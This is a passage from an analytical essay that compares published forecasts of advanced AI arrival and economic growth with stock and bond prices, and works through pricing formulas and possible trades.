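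The effect on share prices depends on why rates rise. Suppose AI permanently adds 0.22 percentage points to the discount rate in the baseline example. If the cause is faster growth and payouts also grow 0.22 points faster, the price stays at $100. If the cause is competition for savings and expected payouts don't change, the price falls to about $92. But borrowing to build data centers is unlikely to raise rates permanently, and if the effect lasted only ten years, the price would fall by about 2 percent.

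## Forecasts of AI timelines compared with market prices

Published estimates of the chance of advanced AI by 2036 run from less than 1 percent to about 75 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in how the questions are worded. A forecaster can expect a computer to pass every exam by 2030 and still expect the economy to grow at its usual rate in 2036. Comparing any of these forecasts with share prices requires knowing which event the forecast describes.

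### General AI in 2030 or in 2050

Forecasters on the website Metaculus predict when someone will develop, test and announce the first general AI system. In October 2026 the median answer of about 1,900 forecasters was November 2030. They gave a 25 percent chance by March 2028 and a 75 percent chance by October 2036. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must assemble a complicated model car, score highly on both academic exam questions and programming problems, and pass a hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. It doesn't have to be cheap or used by any company.

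The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that uses a definition closer to the labor market. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The panel includes AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting political events, also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

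The definitions explain only part of the twenty-year difference. The panel requires AI to be good at every office job and reasonably cheap, but Metaculus requires robotics, which the panel leaves out. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may also be more impressed by the technology than people whom an institute recruits. And the panel's date includes the time it takes to convince most of the panel. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to revise an earlier report on questions worded this way, because it had presented forecasts of how panelists would vote as ordinary probabilities.

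On average, experts on the same panel gave a 24 percent chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as agriculture did, and an 11 percent chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. The total of 35 percent is higher than the panel's probability of general AI by 2040, partly because it is an average, which a few very confident experts can raise, while the other figure uses medians.

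### Automated research in 2027

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. It defines this as AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

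Less than three months earlier, the most confident of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the AI researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR thought that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November 2026.

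All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but that assumption could prove wrong. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

Automating research or programming is also different from automating the economy. In August, one member of the AI Futures Project gave a 60 percent chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. A company could automate all its coding, save its programmers' salaries and earn no more from its customers than before. Automated research could lead to much more, but only if it greatly speeds up progress. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters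 8 percent, that progress would speed up within a few years to the point where two years brought as much as the six from 2018 to 2024.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a target and doesn't belong among these forecasts. Companies set targets partly to motivate staff and attract investors, and a company can miss a target without having misjudged its chances of meeting it.

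### How the dates have moved

Around the start of 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By late October 2025 it had moved to June 2033, as shown on the page of a related question by Anthony (2020). A year later it was back to November 2030. Forecasts should change when there is news, but a median that rises by three years and then falls by two and a half is not precise enough to distinguish 2030 from 2033.

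Surveys of AI researchers have moved further. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) reports that they gave a 10 percent chance by 2027. A straight line between these two points gives 28 percent by 2036, but the answers are three years old.

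Grace and colleagues asked other researchers when machines could do every occupation, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 median for the other question. The review suggests that the question about occupations includes the time companies need to put AI to use. But both questions, as defined by AI Impacts, are about what machines could do, so the difference must come mostly from the wording. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single survey date.

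### Forecasts of growth

Forecasts of economic growth are more relevant to share prices than forecasts of what AI can do, because share prices respond to payouts and investors' wealth. The survey that Morningstar reported is from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance that AI will surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Yet their median forecast for US growth was 2.5 percent a year, both for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049. Even if AI progressed that rapidly, they expected the 2050 economy to be only about 25 percent larger than in their main forecast.

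Karger and colleagues also combined everyone's ranges of uncertainty. The combined chance of growth above 10 percent a year was close to zero for 2025 to 2029. For 2045 to 2049, it was about 0.9 percent among economists and 1.4 percent among AI experts.

Metaculus forecasters expect a larger effect. Their median forecast for world growth five years after general AI arrives is 7.4 percent a year, more than twice the usual rate. They give a 25 percent chance that growth will exceed 11.6 percent, nearly four times the usual rate. Only 35 people answered this question. For growth to reach that level by 2036 on this schedule, general AI would have to arrive by the end of 2031, which has a probability of about 55 percent. If the 25 percent chance holds whenever the AI arrives, multiplying the two probabilities gives about 14 percent. These forecasts therefore imply a 14 percent chance of such growth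 by 2036, compared with a 75 percent chance of general AI by then.

### From a median date to a probability by 2036

A median date doesn't determine the probability of an earlier date. The simplest assumption is that the event has the same chance of happening in every year in which it hasn't happened yet. If the median is M years away, the probability that it happens within T years is then

probability = 1 − 0.5^(T/M)

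For the superforecasters on the expert panel, M is 21.6 years, counted from the survey to the end of 2047, and T is 10.6 years. This gives a 29 percent chance that the event happens by the end of 2036, assuming it happens before 2100. Multiplying by their 80 percent chance that it happens before 2100 gives an overall chance of 23 percent.

The formula can be checked against forecasts that also include quartiles. For the panel's experts, it gives a 21 percent probability by 2036. But the experts gave an 80 percent chance that the event ever happens and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, which makes 20 percent overall. Their probability by 2036 must be lower, between about 12 and 16 percent depending on how much of it falls in the earliest years. For Metaculus, the formula gives 82 percent, but forecasters gave 75 percent. The formula overstates both because it puts too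 much probability on the near future for the experts and too little on long delays for Metaculus. If it overstates the superforecasters' probability as much as the experts', the superforecasters' figure is about 15 percent, not 23.

| Who and when | Event | Probability by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI passes four tests | 75 percent |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work, if nobody slows it down | More than their 35 to 65 percent for 2027 |
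| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at office work | 15 to 23 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 12 to 16 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI matters at least as much as agriculture | About 25 percent |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | World growth above 11.6 percent a year | About 14 percent |
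| Karger and colleagues, economists and AI experts, winter 2025–26 | US growth above 10 percent a year | Less than 1 percent |

The 25 percent figure for AI as important as agriculture assumes that the panel's 35 percent chance by 2040 is spread evenly over the years until then. The last row falls between the survey's two periods.

### The price changes these forecasts would justify

The price formula multiplies the probability that AI arrives, p, by the share of value that comes after arrival, s, and by R − 1, where R is the ratio of the value of payouts after arrival to their value without AI. If arrival is equally likely in each of the next ten years, s is 0.88. The table starts from a market price that reflects zero probability of AI arriving.

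| Probability by 2036 | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 2 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | −0.9 percent | −0.4 percent | +0.9 percent | +3.5 percent |
| 14 percent | −12 percent | −6 percent | +12 percent | +49 percent |
| 75 percent | −66 percent | −33 percent | +66 percent | +264 percent |

Metaculus forecasters give a 75 percent chance to a system that passes four tests, but only a 14 percent chance to very fast growth, so the last row does not show what they think shares should be worth if AI brings a boom. If R is 5 in the futures with very fast growth and 1 in the other futures with general AI, shares should rise by 49 percent rather than 264 percent.

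Hopes for AI may already have raised share prices by 49 percent. Goldman Sachs put the increase in the value of AI-related companies at more than $19 trillion between November 2022 and late 2025, when the S&P 500 was worth about $57 trillion. If all of these companies were in the index and hopes for AI explained the whole increase, the index was 50 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Ordinary profits explain a good part of the increase, so 50 percent is an upper limit. Even so, the estimate shows that the level of share prices doesn't clearly contradict a 14 percent chance of a boom.

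Wachter and Wachter's 4 percent yearly chance of an AI boom implies a 6 percent chance of two or more booms in ten years, and it would take two to raise GDP by about 50 percent. That 6 percent is below the figure derived from Metaculus and well above the probability the economists gave to very fast growth, although the events are not quite the same.

The disagreement is much clearer if investors think general AI will change the value of shares. Suppose investors have priced in a 14 percent chance of general AI, a forecaster puts the chance at 75 percent, and both expect an R of 2. The forecaster would consider shares worth 48 percent more than their price. If both expected an R of 0.5, the forecaster would consider shares worth 29 percent less than their price.

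### Whether investors are right to doubt the forecasts

The gap may exist because the forecasters are wrong. Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, whereas forecasters who post dates online usually lose only reputation. The survey dates shift by 69 years depending on how the question is worded, so they don't seem to reflect firm beliefs. Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward largely because of one report about one company.

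However, recent experience favors the forecasters, at least on what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most of what they predicted for the next six months took six to 18 months.

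The expert panel made a similar mistake. METR measures the longest software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that AI can complete at least 80% of the time. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

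Some forecasts were too low, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on tests of AI research ability. It also points out that people can agree on how quickly test scores will rise and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because some think the tests measure little of what matters. Similarly, an investor could have predicted every score correctly and still doubt that high scores lead to high profits.

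### Inattention and a date four years away

If the forecasters are right, investors may be overlooking AI as they overlooked the effects of births on the demand for toys and beer. Share prices should then start to respond when the event is about four to eight years away. This could explain a gap between share prices and the expert panel, whose median date is 2050, but it is a poor explanation for a gap with Metaculus, whose median date is only four years away. Investors who look just five years ahead should already be pricing in more than two thirds of the Metaculus probability for 2036. Almost any investor looks far enough ahead to take account of Lifland and colleagues' date of 2027.

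The costs of waiting also matter less for near dates, because a fund that expects other investors to change their minds in 2027 doesn't have to hold its position for seven years. Investors who ignore a forecast for next year have probably heard it and either don't believe it or don't think the predicted event would change what shares are worth.

Long-term bond yields fell around AI model releases. Unless the pattern was a coincidence, it also suggests that investors notice AI news, because inattentive investors would not have reacted.

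Inattention is more plausible for the details. Investors may follow every model release and still, like most people, not have worked out what an economy with few office jobs would mean for taxes, wages and payouts in the 2040s. Only 28 Metaculus forecasters have estimated what fraction of Americans will have a job five years after general AI. Their median is 40 percent, compared with about 60 percent today, and their middle range runs from 18 to 56 percent.

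### Agreement about AI, disagreement about growth

Investors may expect roughly the same AI as the forecasters but a much smaller effect on the economy. The survey of economists supports this explanation. Karger and colleagues calculated that most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different views of AI's effects rather than different views of AI progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people agree on the economics but disagree about whether the AI will arrive.

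The economists' most common reason for expecting little extra growth was slow adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to have any measurable effect on productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

The comparison with electricity may not hold for AI that can do research and help install itself. Karger and colleagues cite work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. An economist who expects 3.5 percent growth even with AI that surpasses humans at most tasks is assuming that something else, such as energy or regulation, will limit growth for twenty years.

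Investors who share the economists' view have little reason to pay more for shares. If there is a 14 percent chance of rapid AI progress, and that progress would permanently raise growth by one percentage point after year ten, the baseline price rises by about 7 percent at an unchanged discount rate. The price doesn't change if γ is 1 and the discount rate rises along with growth.

Forecasters don't seem to expect investors to change their minds dramatically about AI companies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel predicted that AI companies would be worth $20 million per employee by 2030, up from $14.2 million. This 41 percent increase works out to roughly 7 to 9 percent a year, which is about the return investors require for holding shares. Some panelists thought the companies were in a bubble. People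 who expected investors to price in transformative AI before 2030 would have given a much higher number, unless they also expected the companies to hire very quickly.

This seems to me the explanation with the most direct evidence.

 It comes from economists, though, and the people who set share prices may think differently.

### Strong beliefs that hardly move the index

Share prices might also already reflect a high probability of AI without any visible effect. In the mixed example that included extinction, gains and losses nearly cancelled and R averaged 0.92. With that R, a 75 percent chance of AI by 2036 lowers the baseline price by only 5 percent. The example assumes a 10 percent chance of human extinction within five years of general AI, while Metaculus forecasters put it at 1 percent. Using their figure raises R to about 1, and the price then hardly changes, so investors with very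 different forecasts about AI could still agree on the price of the index.

They would disagree on the price of a bond. In the same mixed example, with γ equal to 2, a dollar after arrival is worth about half as much on average as a dollar without AI. A 75 percent chance of arrival would lower the price of a thirty-year inflation-protected bond by 37 percent and add about 1.6 percentage points to its yield, while a 14 percent chance would add only about a quarter of a point.

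The actual yield rose by 1.1 percentage points between the end of 2022 and the spring of 2026, and causes other than AI could explain most or all of the rise. This is some evidence that bond investors don't hold the Metaculus view, unless they expect AI to take their wages, because the same 75 percent would then lower the yield.

### What a forecaster could trade on

Someone who is confident about AI but unsure about R has no good reason to buy or sell the whole market. Betting on higher interest rates, as Chow and colleagues suggested, depends on fewer assumptions, because it doesn't matter who earns the profits. But the bet can lose money if the people who buy bonds become poorer.

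Forecasters who expect AI soon could also bet privately. A commenter on Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* offers to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but concedes that a bank loan may have better terms. Suppose a sceptic pays a forecaster $10,000 now, and the forecaster repays $20,000 in four years if general AI has not arrived. With a four-year bank loan at 8 percent, the forecaster would repay about $13,600 whether or not AI arrives. If money keeps its value after AI arrives, the bet costs less on average for a forecaster who thinks AI has more than a 32 percent chance of arriving by then. If money would be worthless after AI arrives, the loan is better, because the forecaster would care only about what they owe if AI does not arrive, and they would owe less on the loan.

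Dividend futures offer a more direct test of the early dates. They extend up to ten years ahead, so a median date of 2030 leaves several years of traded dividends after the expected arrival. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55 percent chance that AI will arrive in time to raise 2035 dividends to 2.3 times their futures price, and expects them to match that price otherwise. On average, the dividends would then be 72 percent above the price, a gain of about 6 percent a year over nine years. The forecaster would need to predict only what companies will pay in 2035, not interest rates or share valuations. But there is little trading in contracts that far ahead, and companies may still be holding back dividends in 2035 to build more data centers.
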